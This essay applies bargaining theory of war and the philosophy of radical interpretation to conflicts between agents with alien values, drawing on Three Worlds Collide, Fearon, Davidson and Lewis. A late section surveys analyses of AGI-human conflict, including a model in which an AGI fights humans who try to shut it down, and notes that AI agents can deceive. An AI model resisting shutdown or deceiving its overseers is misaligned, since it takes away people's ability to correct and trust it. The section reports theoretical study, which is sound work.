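Whether meddlesome agents should trade reforms or leave each other alone depends on how much they care about each other's behavior compared with their own. Suppose two towns have different funeral customs and each finds the other's appalling. Each values keeping its own custom at 1 and ending the other's at m. If they tolerate each other, each gets 1. If both give up their customs, each gets m. If they fight a war that does no damage, each is equally likely to win, and the winner decides both customs, the expected value for each is (1 + m)/2.

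If m is 0.5, war is worth 0.75, so toleration is better. If m is 3, war is worth 2, but giving up both customs is worth 3. Prude and Lewd are like the towns with an m of 3, because each minds what the other reads more than what he reads himself. One of the two arrangements beats war unless m is exactly 1. If the towns have different values of m, they are exactly opposed when the two values multiply to 1, the same condition as for ill will. Meddlesome agents therefore usually have a settlement available, although it may require them to change how they live.

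### Wanting the other gone, forbidding things and refusing to deal

One agent may want another not to exist. If the other wants to exist and neither cares about anything else, there are only two outcomes and the agents rank them in opposite orders, so no settlement is possible. But people who say they want an enemy gone often want something else. A shepherd who wants the wolves dead may be content with a good fence. If the shepherd would still mind wolves living on the other side, a fence won't settle the conflict, but an intermediate outcome, such as fewer wolves, might. Wolves that could bargain might accept that if they were otherwise likely to be wiped out.

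An agent has an *absolute prohibition* if nothing could persuade it to accept a certain act, or even a tiny chance of that act. No ordinary utility function can represent this, because such a function would assign the act a finite value, and a small enough chance of the act would then be worth taking for some benefit.

Prohibitions on the agent's own acts rarely cause trouble. A pacifist who will never kill can sign any treaty that doesn't require killing. Someone who holds that nobody may ever kill a cow has a meddlesome preference without limit, and the butcher next door has a problem. They can still settle if the cow's defender thinks ten killings are worse than one, because a deal that reduces the number is then worth having. If the defender thinks one killing is as bad as a million and expects at least one whatever happens, the prohibition gives no reason to fight, and other interests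 can decide. The trouble comes when the defender thinks that total victory might stop every killing, and that even a small chance of this is worth any cost. (How people with sacred values, which they refuse to trade for money or other ordinary goods, behave in real disputes is a separate question.)

Finally, some agents object to bargaining itself. Suppose the forester bears the farmer no ill will but thinks signing a treaty with a farmer is a disgrace as bad as losing 15 units of land. The forester now needs more than 55 units from a treaty instead of 40. The farmer would still concede up to 60, so they could sign. If the disgrace were as bad as losing 25 units, the forester would need more than 65, which is more than the farmer would concede. They might still settle without a treaty if each stopped at the river in the middle and left the other alone. That wouldn't work with an agent that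 also objected to coexistence and counted anything short of victory as a defeat.

### The plot of *Three Worlds Collide*

Yudkowsky's 2009 novella *Three Worlds Collide* describes a conflict between meddlesome agents in detail. A human starship, the *Impossible Possible World*, goes to find out why a route between the stars has flared up. It arrives just after a nova, an explosion on a star's surface, and meets two alien ships. Translation is quick, so the three species soon know what they disagree about.

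The first aliens are the Babyeaters, whom humans meet in the opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens* (Yudkowsky, 2009). These crystalline creatures may have a hundred children at a time and eat nearly all of them. The children can think and talk, and they scream as their parents eat them. The custom began when the Babyeaters' ancestors could not feed all their young, and tribes punished parents who spared their own. Their other moral feelings grew out of the same instinct, and their word for "good" literally means "to eat children". They could now alter themselves to have only one child each, but they don't want to.

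In other ways they are good neighbours. They have been at peace for centuries, and they leave their shields down when they meet the humans. They send a long poem urging humans to eat their own children, with arguments about evolution and loyalty. Neither species expects the other to convert it.

The humans can't bear to let the children die, since each one may take a month to die in its parent's stomach. But they don't want to exterminate or imprison all the Babyeaters. If the humans altered the Babyeaters to have one child at a time, the Babyeaters would grow up hating themselves for having none to eat.

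The third species, the Superhappies, share thoughts through sex and have abolished pain among themselves. They feel other creatures' suffering as their own, and most of their crew collapse when they learn about the Babyeaters. They are also horrified by humans, who still put up with bodily pain, embarrassment and unhappy love affairs. Akon, who leads the human crew, protests that humans chose to live this way. The Superhappies' spokeswoman, the Lady 3rd, replies that this "matters less to our values than to yours", and adds that human children in pain just want it to stop. Her species' technology is so advanced that humans couldn't hope to resist it by force.

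The Lady 3rd proposes to combine the three species' utility functions and compensate each species for what it gives up.

| Species | How it would change | What it would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | eat children only before they become conscious; give up pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | two other species that also eat infants |
| Humans | give up pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles; have extra infants and eat most of them before they become conscious | no more deaths of conscious Babyeater children; Superhappies with art and a sense of humour |
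| Superhappies | have and eat extra infants in the same way; learn to want more complex pleasures | an end to suffering among the other two species |

She expects the Babyeaters to refuse, in which case the Superhappies will change them by force. Akon says he can't speak for all humankind, but he himself is inclined to accept. The Superhappies then destroy the Babyeaters' ship, explaining that their negotiations have failed.

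By this time the human engineer has discovered, from the Babyeaters' scientific data, that a starship can make a star explode, which would also destroy the *starlines*, the only routes through space to it. If the humans blew up the star where they had all met, the Superhappies couldn't reach humanity. But then the humans couldn't reach the Babyeater children, and Akon isn't willing to abandon them.

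Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the "Normal Ending", the agreement goes ahead. A quarter of the ship's crew and many people on Earth kill themselves when they hear the terms, and many parents kill their children. The Superhappies arrive in ships that humans now find beautiful, and take Akon away to change him along with the others.

In the "True Ending", the ship's Confessor, whose job is to guard the crew's sanity, knocks Akon out and takes command. He returns to Huygens, a colony of fifteen billion people on the route to Earth, and has the crew destroy its star. The colony has less than four hours to evacuate, and most of its people die along with the crew. The Superhappies can no longer reach the rest of humanity, but they can still rescue the Babyeater children. In a note quoted in the comments on the fifth chapter, *Three Worlds Decide* (Yudkowsky, 2009), Yudkowsky said this ending would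 become the true one only if a reader suggested it in time. Several commenters proposed destroying Huygens.

### Did the three species have a settlement?

No species in the story bears another ill will, wants it dead for its own sake or needs its territory. The Superhappies introduce themselves by saying they love humans and want them to be super happy. The conflict comes from meddlesome preferences, some of them close to absolute prohibitions. The Babyeaters' custom, unlike Prude's reading, has victims who object to it, so the humans deny that it is a private matter. The Superhappies make the same argument about human children.

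The Lady 3rd's plan resembles the deal between Prude and Lewd, since each species would give up some of its own way of life to improve the others'. It appeals to agents who care more about how others live than about how they live themselves. The Superhappies seem to be such agents, because they will start eating infants if it helps to end suffering elsewhere, but the Babyeaters are not. The humans are divided, and the pilot's last message to humanity is "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!" The plan would also require the humans to become people who would approve of it. Their later approval can't count in its favour, because they have to decide by the values they have now.

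The Babyeaters rejected the plan, so it was not a settlement for them, however carefully the Superhappies balanced everyone's values. They also had little to gain by agreeing, because the Superhappies intended to impose the changes anyway and, in the Normal Ending, adopt some Babyeater values despite the refusal.

Whether humans do better to accept the Superhappies' plan depends on what they could do if they refused. If they had no means of defence, the Superhappies would impose the same changes by force, so accepting would at least avoid a hopeless war. Once humans could close the route to Earth, they could refuse and keep their nature, though they would lose Huygens. The Confessor preferred that to the plan. Some other deal might still have suited both sides.

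A commenter on *Three Worlds Decide* proposed a deal in which the humans would threaten to blow up the star where they had met unless the Superhappies promised to rescue the Babyeater children and leave humanity alone. In the True Ending, the Superhappies can rescue those children but can't change the rest of humanity. The deal would have given them the same outcome without destroying Huygens. It would have worked only if the Superhappies had believed the threat and kept their word, though by their own account they never say anything they don't believe.

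Another commenter suggested altering humans so that they felt pain only if they chose to. That would have met the Lady 3rd's complaint that children suffer without having chosen it. The Superhappies might still have minded the pain of adults who chose it, but they might have preferred this to losing contact with humanity. The Confessor tells the president of the Huygens Central Clearinghouse that the two species' values are incompatible, but nobody on his ship had made the Superhappies a counter-offer.

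## Why would agents fight when both could gain from a settlement?

Agents sometimes go to war even though both would have preferred some available deal. So we can't conclude that an agent's values rule out a compromise just because it is fighting us. Fearon wrote his 1995 article mainly to explain such wars. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a war over some land, and the war would hurt each side as much as losing 10% of the land. Fighting is then worth 50% of the land to A and 30% to B, so by Fearon's formula both would do better with any split that gives A between 50% and 70%.

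Many common explanations of war don't explain why A and B would fail to reach a deal in this range. The lack of a world government explains why states are able to fight, but not why they would choose war over a treaty that spares them its losses. Even if A expects to gain more than it loses by fighting, a treaty could give A the same gains without the losses. Fearon accepts that some leaders are irrational and that others leave their citizens to bear the harm of their wars, but he sets those cases aside and asks why rational leaders who consider all the harm might still fight. He finds three possible reasons: they have secrets and a motive to bluff, they can't make binding promises, or they want something they can't divide.

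### Secrets and bluffs

In the simplest case, A doesn't know how much damage B would suffer from a war. It might be 0.05 or 0.3, and A thinks the two are equally likely. If A demands 0.65 of the land, B will give way in either case. If A demands 0.9, B will give way only if the damage would be 0.3. Otherwise they fight, which is worth 0.5 to A. The larger demand is worth ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7 on average, which is more than 0.65, so A makes it and accepts an even chance of war.

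B could tell A how much a war would harm it. But a B that dreaded war would gain by claiming it didn't, so A has no reason to believe what B says. Fearon proves that if talking doesn't itself change the payoffs in a game like this, and A doesn't pick its demand at random, A will demand the same amount whatever B says.

He finds the same problem in the July 1914 crisis that led to the First World War. Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia by Germany's ally, Austria. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect. The German chancellor hid how strongly he supported Austria because he didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor. As a result, Britain's foreign secretary may not have realised until late in the crisis that he needed to warn Germany more strongly.

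A state can make its threats more believable by taking a step that might start a war, such as mobilising its army, because a bluffer wouldn't dare to take that risk.

States also have secrets about their strength. If A and B each thought they had a 75% chance of winning, A would want more than 0.65 of the land and B would offer at most 0.35. Rational leaders who shared all their information should arrive at the same estimate, so Fearon asks what stops them from sharing it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50% chance. Japan had better spies and knew how much its army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had revealed its plan to win, the plan might no longer have worked.

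Most crises involve secrets, and many end peacefully. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. He compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. In the example above, A makes the same demand of both kinds of B, and whether war follows depends on which kind it faces.

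Secrets also don't seem to explain every war, as the political scientist Robert Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Some civil wars last for decades, even though each side usually has a good idea of what the other can and will do after a few years of fighting. In the late 1930s, Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and it became more willing to fight as it found out. A few days before the war began, Lord Halifax, the British foreign secretary, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. If uncertainty had been the only obstacle, learning what Hitler wanted should have helped Britain make a deal.

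Halifax's remark does not necessarily mean that the two sides' aims were incompatible. Powell lists the fate of Czechoslovakia in 1938 among disputes whose outcome changes each side's strength in the next one. More land in the east would presumably also have made Germany stronger, and nobody could have held Hitler to a promise to stop there.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon illustrates the problem of unenforceable promises with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often deter betrayal by threatening to retaliate, but that threat doesn't work here because the victim would be dead.

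States are in a similar position if attacking first greatly improves their chances. Suppose A would win 75% of wars that it started but only 45% of wars that B started, and each side's cost is still 0.1. A will attack unless its share is more than 0.65, and B will attack unless A's share is less than 0.55. No division keeps both from attacking. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been enough to start a war. European leaders in 1914 thought that striking first was a great advantage, but they had been living in peace with the same weapons. He thinks such an advantage is more likely to narrow the range of workable deals and so make other problems worse.

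A side that expects to become weaker has a different reason to attack now. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods. B has a 40% chance of winning a war in the first period but only 10% in any later one. A war lowers each side's total payoff by 0.1, and the winner gets the prize in that period and every later one. If B fights in the first period, its expected payoff is 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 = 3.9.

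If B waits until the second period, it can expect only 0.1 × 9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war. In Fearon's model, A makes the demands, so it will leave B just enough to prevent a war, a total of 0.8 over the last nine periods. In the first period, A can give B at most the whole prize, which is worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.8 to B, so B attacks.

If both sides kept to a treaty that gave B 40% of the prize in every period, each would do better than in an immediate war. B would get 4 instead of an expected 3.9, and A would get 6 instead of an expected 5.9. But from the second period on, A could expect 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 = 8 from fighting and only 5.4 from the treaty. A would therefore have good reason to break the treaty as soon as it became stronger. B knows this, so it can't rely on A's promise, even if A means it when the treaty is signed.

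Powell uses a more generous limit, which allows B to bargain hard later. Since A could get 8 of the last 9 prizes by fighting, B could get at most 1 of them, so peace would be worth at most 2 to B, which is still much less than 3.9.

Powell's analysis shows that this happens only when power shifts quickly. If B's chance of winning fell by only 0.05 in each period until it reached 0.1, A could keep the peace throughout. It would have to give B 0.85 of the prize in the first period, 0.75 in the second and smaller shares after that. A would end up just as strong, but each of B's losses would be small enough for A to make up for.

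Powell treats the advantage of striking first as another rapid shift in power, since a state that holds back gives the advantage to its opponent. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) accept this comparison but object that such theories don't explain how fighting solves the problem of trust. The ten-period example avoids this difficulty by assuming that one war settles everything. In real wars, both sides usually survive and still have to find terms they can trust.

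In Fearon's model, a declining state fears the peace terms it will later have to accept, rather than a later attack by its rival. Fearon thinks this fear contributed to the First World War. German and Austrian leaders expected Russia to become much stronger and to use its strength in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use them to demand more, and the two countries fought a war that Fearon thinks both clearly wished to avoid.

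In all these models, the two sides can understand each other's motives perfectly. B would accept 40% of the prize if someone could guarantee it. Without a guarantee, B would refuse every promise A made, and an outsider might think B wanted only war. A might also be able to prevent the war by giving up part of what was about to make it stronger. European states sometimes did something similar when they let their rivals make gains to match their own.

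### Indivisible prizes

Only one person at a time can be king of Spain. If A and B fight over the throne with the same odds and costs as before, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Giving either side's candidate the throne would leave the other side with nothing, so one of them would always prefer to fight. Fearon accepts that this could cause a war in principle, but he doubts that it often does, because states can usually pay each other, link one dispute to another or take turns. Before the Franco-Prussian War, which began with a dispute over the Spanish throne, he says probably nobody thought of having the two candidates alternate. He thinks that arrangement would have broken too many conventions to work, although it is possible to share a throne.

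Powell goes further and argues that indivisible prizes don't explain war even in principle. A war is already a kind of lottery for the throne, but one in which both sides suffer losses from fighting. If A and B drew lots instead, with a 60% chance for A, the draw would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both would prefer it to war.

If A loses the draw, accepting the result gives it nothing, while going to war is still worth 0.5, so it has a reason to fight. Powell compares this to two firms that could avoid the cost of a trial by going to an arbitrator, which helps only if the loser can't then go to court anyway. He concludes that indivisibility is a commitment problem, which reduces Fearon's three reasons to two. Lotteries between agents who like risk have the same problem.

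Powell's argument assumes that A and B care who gets the throne and what it costs, but not how they decide. Some people might be so offended by drawing lots for a crown that they would rather fight, even if somebody could enforce the result. Their refusal would come from their values, because the throne is just as indivisible for people who don't mind a lottery.

### Fear between strangers

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that where no common power keeps order, even people who are content with what they have may attack first, because they can't be sure that others are equally content. In a related problem, which scholars of international relations call the *security dilemma*, a state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less secure, and they may arm in response. The political scientist John Herz wrote about it under that name in 1950, and Robert Jervis later developed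 the idea. Fearon agrees that the dilemma can cause arms races but objects that it doesn't explain war by itself, because two frightened states could still look for a deal.

Suppose two strangers each get 10 if both hold back. If one attacks and the other holds back, the attacker gets 8 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 3. Neither wants to attack if the other will hold back. But if one of them thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will hold back, holding back is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and attacking is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6. If the chance seems any lower, attacking is better. Game theorists call attacking the *risk-dominant* choice in this game, because it is better for someone who has no idea what the other will do and assumes even odds.

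Schelling suggested that this sort of fear might grow, since each stranger has to worry about what the other fears. Fearon thinks two states in this position could easily solve the problem by talking.

Two civilisations on different planets might be unable to communicate well enough to reach a settlement. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue that people learn an unknown language by interacting with its speakers in a shared setting. Radio messages between the stars would lack that setting, and replies might take far too long for a real exchange, so the two civilisations could send each other signals without communicating. The paper's informal analysis suggests that fear could then push both towards the risk-dominant choice and perhaps destroy them, a situation it calls a "Hobbesian trap". It concludes that even the location of an alien civilisation would be dangerous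 to spread.

This danger depends on what else each civilisation believes about the galaxy. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many others exist unseen, which in turn suggests that something may be stopping civilisations from attacking each other. If both sides drew this conclusion, neither would expect an attack and they would avoid the trap. *Game of active search for extraterrestrial intelligence* considers a galaxy in which some civilisations want to talk and others want to exploit us. It recommends sending some messages, though perhaps extremely few, and fewer as the risk rises. Nobody has observed an alien civilisation, so these models can't be checked against evidence and their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions.

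Fear could also lead agents to attack us even if they shared most of our values. *Alien Axiology*, a post on an internet forum, imagines aliens who promise not to harm us and then kill billions of people. They explain that humans have a long history of violence and would one day have wiped them out. (The post argues that intelligent species tend to become cooperative.) These aliens neither object to how we live nor want what we have. If they had known we would never attack them, or if we could have bound ourselves not to, they would have had no reason to break their promise.

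### Would more capable agents avoid these wars?

Agents much more capable than humans might be better at proving what they know and binding themselves to their promises. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines this possibility for artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which are AI systems with broadly human capabilities or better. It argues that AGIs would fight wars damaging to themselves only if they gained the ability to fight such wars before the ability to avoid them.

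Agents could fight for two reasons even when both would gain from a settlement. While several AI systems are gaining power quickly, each might find it risky to adopt tools that would let the others inspect it or hold it to its promises. There may also be limits to what any computer can prove about itself or commit itself to.

Agents may also fight because of *miscoordination*, in which they want to avoid a war but fail to settle on the same deal. Suppose A and B both know that any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war. A binds itself to fight unless it gets at least 0.68, while B binds itself to fight if A gets more than 0.52. Either demand would have been acceptable on its own, but together these binding promises cause a war, even though neither side lacks information or the ability to commit.

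*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the same point about AI agents. People and other agents may have little reason to trust them, because they can deceive and their owners can easily create or destroy them. Giving them a way to make binding commitments could help, but it could start a "commitment race", in which each agent hurries to commit before the others do.

More information can also do harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that in some games a well-informed AI that tries to help a defender leaves the defender worse off. For example, raiders might steal a few sheep from a town if they don't know how strong its wall is, stay away if they know it is strong, and sack the town if they know it is weak. An AI that knows the truth will announce it whenever the wall is strong, to save the sheep. The raiders can then work out that the wall is weak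 when the AI is silent. If being sacked is bad enough, the town would have been better off on average without the AI, unless the AI could bind itself to say nothing in either case.

Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to humans and AGIs in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* and finds both of Fearon's main problems especially likely. Humans find it hard to measure what an AI can do or understand how it works, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. AI capabilities may also grow in sudden jumps, causing the kind of rapid shift in power that makes promises worthless. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar argument about countries. A state that expects a rival to build a superintelligent AI first is in much the same position as B before its chances fall. None of these problems requires either side to have aims that the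 other couldn't accept.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a harsher case, in which humans either trust an AGI or try to shut it down, and the AGI either cooperates or fights. If the AGI would gain at least as much from fighting as from cooperating, the only stable outcome is that the humans try to shut it down and it fights. If the AGI expects the humans to try to shut it down, fighting may become more attractive to it, so fear can cause a conflict that wouldn't otherwise have happened. But the game gives each side only two options, so it can't show whether they could have made a deal.

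### Wars that information and promises would not prevent

Suppose each side could verify everything the other knew and wanted, and an incorruptible third party enforced every promise. Japan and Russia could then have compared their strength before 1904, each bound not to exploit what it learned. B would be sure of its 40% in every period, and the loser of a lottery for a throne would have to accept the result. Wars caused by such obstacles don't show that either side's values rule out a settlement. Two agents with clashing ultimatums might still fight, but only because they hadn't agreed how to choose between deals that both would accept. Agreeing beforehand to toss a coin between their demands would have avoided the war.

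Strictly opposed agents would still fight, since neither information nor promises can create a deal that both prefer. Agents would also fight if each had enough ill will to accept heavy losses to see the other lose. Fearon also mentions that some agents might enjoy fighting for its own sake. Suppose A still has a 60% chance of winning, but enjoys war enough that fighting brings it a net gain of 0.2 instead of a cost of 0.1. A would then need more than 0.8 of the land to stay at peace, while B would still concede at most 0.7. They could avoid a war only if B had something else to offer, such as a tournament that A would enjoy as much.

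An overwhelmingly strong agent might also keep fighting if it would lose nothing by doing so, but that would be because of its strength rather than its values.

Misinformation can also start a war more easily between agents who care enormously about the prize, because their bargaining range is narrow. If A and B each had a cost of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the range of shares that both preferred to war would run from 0.59 to 0.61. If A then thought its chance of winning was more than two percentage points higher than B thought it was, no deal would be acceptable to both. With costs of 0.1, the difference would have to be more than twenty points. Accurate information would prevent the war in either case, but the agents who care more would need to know each other's strength almost exactly.

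## Can agents with nothing in common understand each other?

Sharing information can prevent a war only if each side can work out what the other means. That would be hopeless with varelse in Card's original sense, since no conversation with them is possible. But an influential argument by the American philosopher Donald Davidson implies that we could never have good reason to believe that a speaking, thinking being of this kind exists. He thought that any evidence that a creature's noises were impossible to interpret would also be evidence that they weren't speech.

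### Davidson's argument

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) argues against the idea that two peoples could have concepts so different that they had no corresponding beliefs. He assumes that nobody could then translate either people's language into the other's. In his main argument, he imagines someone who meets speakers of an unknown language and has to work out what they mean from scratch.

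1. We can't tell what the speakers mean without knowing a good deal about what they believe, and we can't tell in any detail what they believe without knowing what they mean.
2. At best, we can observe which sentences they accept as true, and when.
3. Whether someone accepts a sentence depends on both its meaning and their beliefs. If a woman says "blip" whenever it rains, "blip" may mean "it's raining". It may also mean "it's dry", if she is always wrong about the weather.
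4. If she could be wrong about everything, her words could mean anything. So we have to begin by assuming that speakers are mostly right, and match the sentences they accept to things that we think are true at the time.
5. Anyone we manage to interpret will therefore agree with us about most things. If no such matching works, we have no reason to think that the noises express beliefs.

Philosophers call the assumption in step 4 the *principle of charity*, a name that N. L. Wilson introduced in 1959 in a discussion of proper names. Davidson later admitted that the name was a misnomer, since an interpreter isn't doing the speaker a favour. "Charity is forced on us", he writes, because interpretation can't start without it.

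People rely on the same principle in everyday conversation. In Davidson's example, you and a friend watch a ketch sail past, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands.) Your friend may have mistaken the boat, but if he has good eyes and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. Even if he did make a mistake, you can describe it only because you both agree that a boat with masts is sailing past. Davidson thinks charity leaves room for disagreement, but that two people must agree on a lot before they can disagree about anything in particular.

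He also considers two ways a totally alien language might still seem possible. In one, we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but we can't translate Plutonian into English. We would then seem to know of a language that we can't understand. Davidson asks how we know that the Saturnian is translating. If the Saturnian tells us so, but what he says he is translating makes no sense to us, we should wonder whether we have understood his Saturnian.

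The other suggestion is that aliens might organise the same world in a completely different way. Davidson compares this to organising a closet, which we can only do by arranging the things in it. To say that aliens sort things differently, we have to say which things they sort, and then we are already translating some of what they think. If we say instead that their theory fits all the evidence, Davidson thinks we are only saying that it is true, and he doesn't think we understand what it is for a sentence to be true apart from being able to translate it.

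If Davidson is right, a Plikt who said that some aliens think and talk but that nobody could ever interpret them would have trouble explaining what she meant by "think" and "talk". His argument doesn't show that we could converse with every creature that has a mind. A creature that took a thousand years to finish a sentence might be interpretable in principle, but no human would live long enough to hear a whole sentence.

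### From beliefs to desires

Interpreting what someone does raises the same difficulty as interpreting what they say. A man who drinks from a cup may be thirsty and think it holds water, or he may want to die and think it holds poison. So Davidson wrote that an interpreter should try to find the other person "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own standards. In a later lecture, *Expressing Evaluations*, he argued that we have to find enough shared values in others for our differences with them to make sense.

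Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) draws on decision theory, which offers a way to separate beliefs from desires. Suppose an alien will pay at most 4 shells for a ticket that wins a crystal if it rains. If the value it puts on shells grows in proportion to their number, it might think rain is 80% likely and value the crystal at 5 shells, or think rain is 40% likely and value the crystal at 10. The mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out in the 1920s how to tell such cases apart. We look for an event that the alien doesn't otherwise care about, such as a tossed shell landing face up. If the alien wants the crystal but doesn't mind whether it wins on "face up" or "face down", it must think the two are equally likely. We can then use gambles on the shell to measure how much it values other things, and use those values to measure its other beliefs.

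Ramsey's method doesn't assume that the alien shares any of our values, but it does assume that the alien understands the ticket as we do. We can't check that assumption without interpreting the alien.

### A creature that brings fruit

Suppose explorers land on a planet, and every morning a creature leaves a blue fruit outside their camp. Each row of this table lists beliefs and desires that would make leaving the fruit sensible for the creature.

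| Reading | What the creature believes | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| host | the fruit will feed the explorers | the explorers to live |
| poisoner | the fruit will kill the explorers | the explorers to die |
| worshipper | fruit on that spot makes the sun rise | the sun to rise |
| collector | the fruit will lie where it is put | fruit on that spot at dawn, for no further reason |
| farmer | the fruit will fatten the explorers | to eat the explorers |

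The host and the poisoner could behave identically in everything that affects whether the explorers live. Suppose the host thinks the explorers have a 90% chance of surviving if it brings fruit and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If it values their survival at 1 and their death at 0, bringing fruit is worth 0.9 and staying at home is worth 0.2. The poisoner instead thinks they have a 90% chance of dying if it brings fruit and a 20% chance if it doesn't, and it values their death at 1 and their survival at 0, so the two options are again worth 0.9 and 0.2. Survival and death can be swapped in the same way for anything else the creature might do to help or harm them, so we can never tell from its choices alone which reading is right.

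Charity about beliefs gives us a reason to reject the poisoner interpretation. If the creature has watched the explorers eat the fruit for a month and grow stronger, it has every reason to think that the fruit is good for them. The poisoner would have to ignore this evidence every day, without any explanation. Davidson leaves room for errors that we can explain, and the worshipper's error about the fruit may be one of them. Humans have held similar beliefs, and the explorers might learn how the creature came by this one.

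If the creature is a farmer, its beliefs are all true, so charity counts against this reading only if it also covers desires and leads us to prefer interpreting the creature as kind. Explorers who relied on that preference might be eaten. They would do better to see whether the creature lets them leave, or what it does with other animals it has fattened.

Charity about beliefs is therefore enough to identify an enemy. Once we know roughly what a creature thinks its actions will do, we can infer what it wants from its choices, whether or not we want the same thing. The arsonist who wants as little forest as possible is easy to interpret, because he and the forester agree about which trees are dry and which way the wind is blowing. The forester can predict what he will do by working out what would be worst for the forest.

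A follower of Davidson might answer that the arsonist still shares many of our lesser desires, such as wanting his matches to stay dry. But he wants dry matches only to burn the forest. Two agents who reason from ends to means will often want the same tools even when their ends differ, so a shared desire for tools is not evidence of shared ends.

### Lewis and Karl

David Lewis, another American philosopher, takes up the same problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), which began as a response to Davidson, according to Stalnaker in *Lewis on Intentionality*. Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the particles in his body, but nothing about his mind. He asks how the physical facts settle what Karl believes, wants and means. He treats whether anyone could find this out as a separate question. On this approach, a creature might have definite beliefs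 and desires even if no explorer ever discovered them.

Lewis proposes six constraints on a correct interpretation. Two concern Karl's mind directly. The Rationalization Principle requires that his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis's version of charity requires that Karl believe and want roughly what we would if we had his history. The other four concern Karl's language: he mostly tries to speak truthfully, his sentences get their meanings from a finite set of rules, what he says normally reveals what he believes, and his beliefs stay the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

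Davidson starts from the sentences that people accept. Lewis prefers to work out Karl's attitudes from all his behaviour first, then interpret his words. He thinks Davidson's method relies too much on language as a sign of belief and too little on what people do without speaking. The fruit-bringer hasn't spoken, so Lewis's order suits it better.

Lewis's principle of charity makes a surprisingly strong assumption about values. He suggests that there must be some common set of basic values that would produce roughly our desires if combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's if combined with his. If this were exactly true of everyone with a mind, nobody could have basic values different from ours, and varelse in the later sense would be impossible by definition. But Lewis says it is only approximately true, because training can change someone's basic values, as when a person learns to like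 raw eel. He also draws his constraints from common-sense knowledge about persons, which we learned from living among humans. A species with a different evolutionary history could presumably have values much further from ours than that person's are. If its behaviour made sense only on the assumption that it wanted us dead, the Rationalization Principle would conflict with charity, and it would be odd to favour charity.

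Lewis (1983) later argued in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* that we should interpret a whole kind of creature instead of one individual. He compares Karl to a defective pocket calculator. If an internal state stores a certain number in every normal calculator of that model, it also stores that number in the defective one, even if it no longer does its usual job there. Explorers who have met only one alien can't tell whether it is typical.

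Several interpretations might also fit equally well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces this worry to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that there is never a single correct account of what people mean and believe. Lewis accepts that different compromises between his constraints may tie, leaving some facts about Karl's mind unsettled. But he refuses to believe that two quite different accounts could both fit perfectly, and says that a proof that they could would show only that he had missed a constraint. The host and the farmer don't pose this problem, because they would act differently once the explorers were fat.

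### Nagel's reply

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel objects to Davidson's move from what we could recognise as a mind to what could be one. Nagel thinks that reality may include things humans could never conceive of. Someone with a permanent mental age of nine, he points out, will never understand the general theory of relativity. If all humans were like that, relativity would still be true, and a philosopher among them would be wrong to argue that the idea of truths beyond their understanding made no sense. There might be beings who can understand things we can't, just as ordinary adults can understand things that those people couldn't.

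Such beings might understand us very well. Davidson says in passing that he will neglect cases where translation works in only one direction, but this looks like an important one. They could choose to talk to us in our own language about food and weather and keep the rest to themselves.

But Nagel's example doesn't establish that a mind could be wholly alien. A nine-year-old and a physicist agree about everyday things such as tables and rain, so each can interpret much of what the other says. Davidson accepts that translation can fail in part when most of it succeeds. Nagel needs the further claim that the part we couldn't understand might grow until it was the whole. His example gives no reason to think this impossible, but it doesn't show what such a mind would be like either. Nagel would say that our failure to imagine one proves nothing.

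A partial failure of understanding could be enough to prevent a settlement. Suppose the superior beings want something we can't conceive of, and our cities are in the way. We could discuss the cities with them in detail and never learn what to offer instead.

### Wittgenstein's lion

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in the *Philosophical Investigations*, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him" (Elizabeth Anscombe's translation). In *Understanding the Lion for Real*, Sandis (2025) calls the reception of this remark "incredibly muddled". He quotes one critic who suggests that Wittgenstein should have watched some animals, since lions communicate in ways that people can learn to follow.

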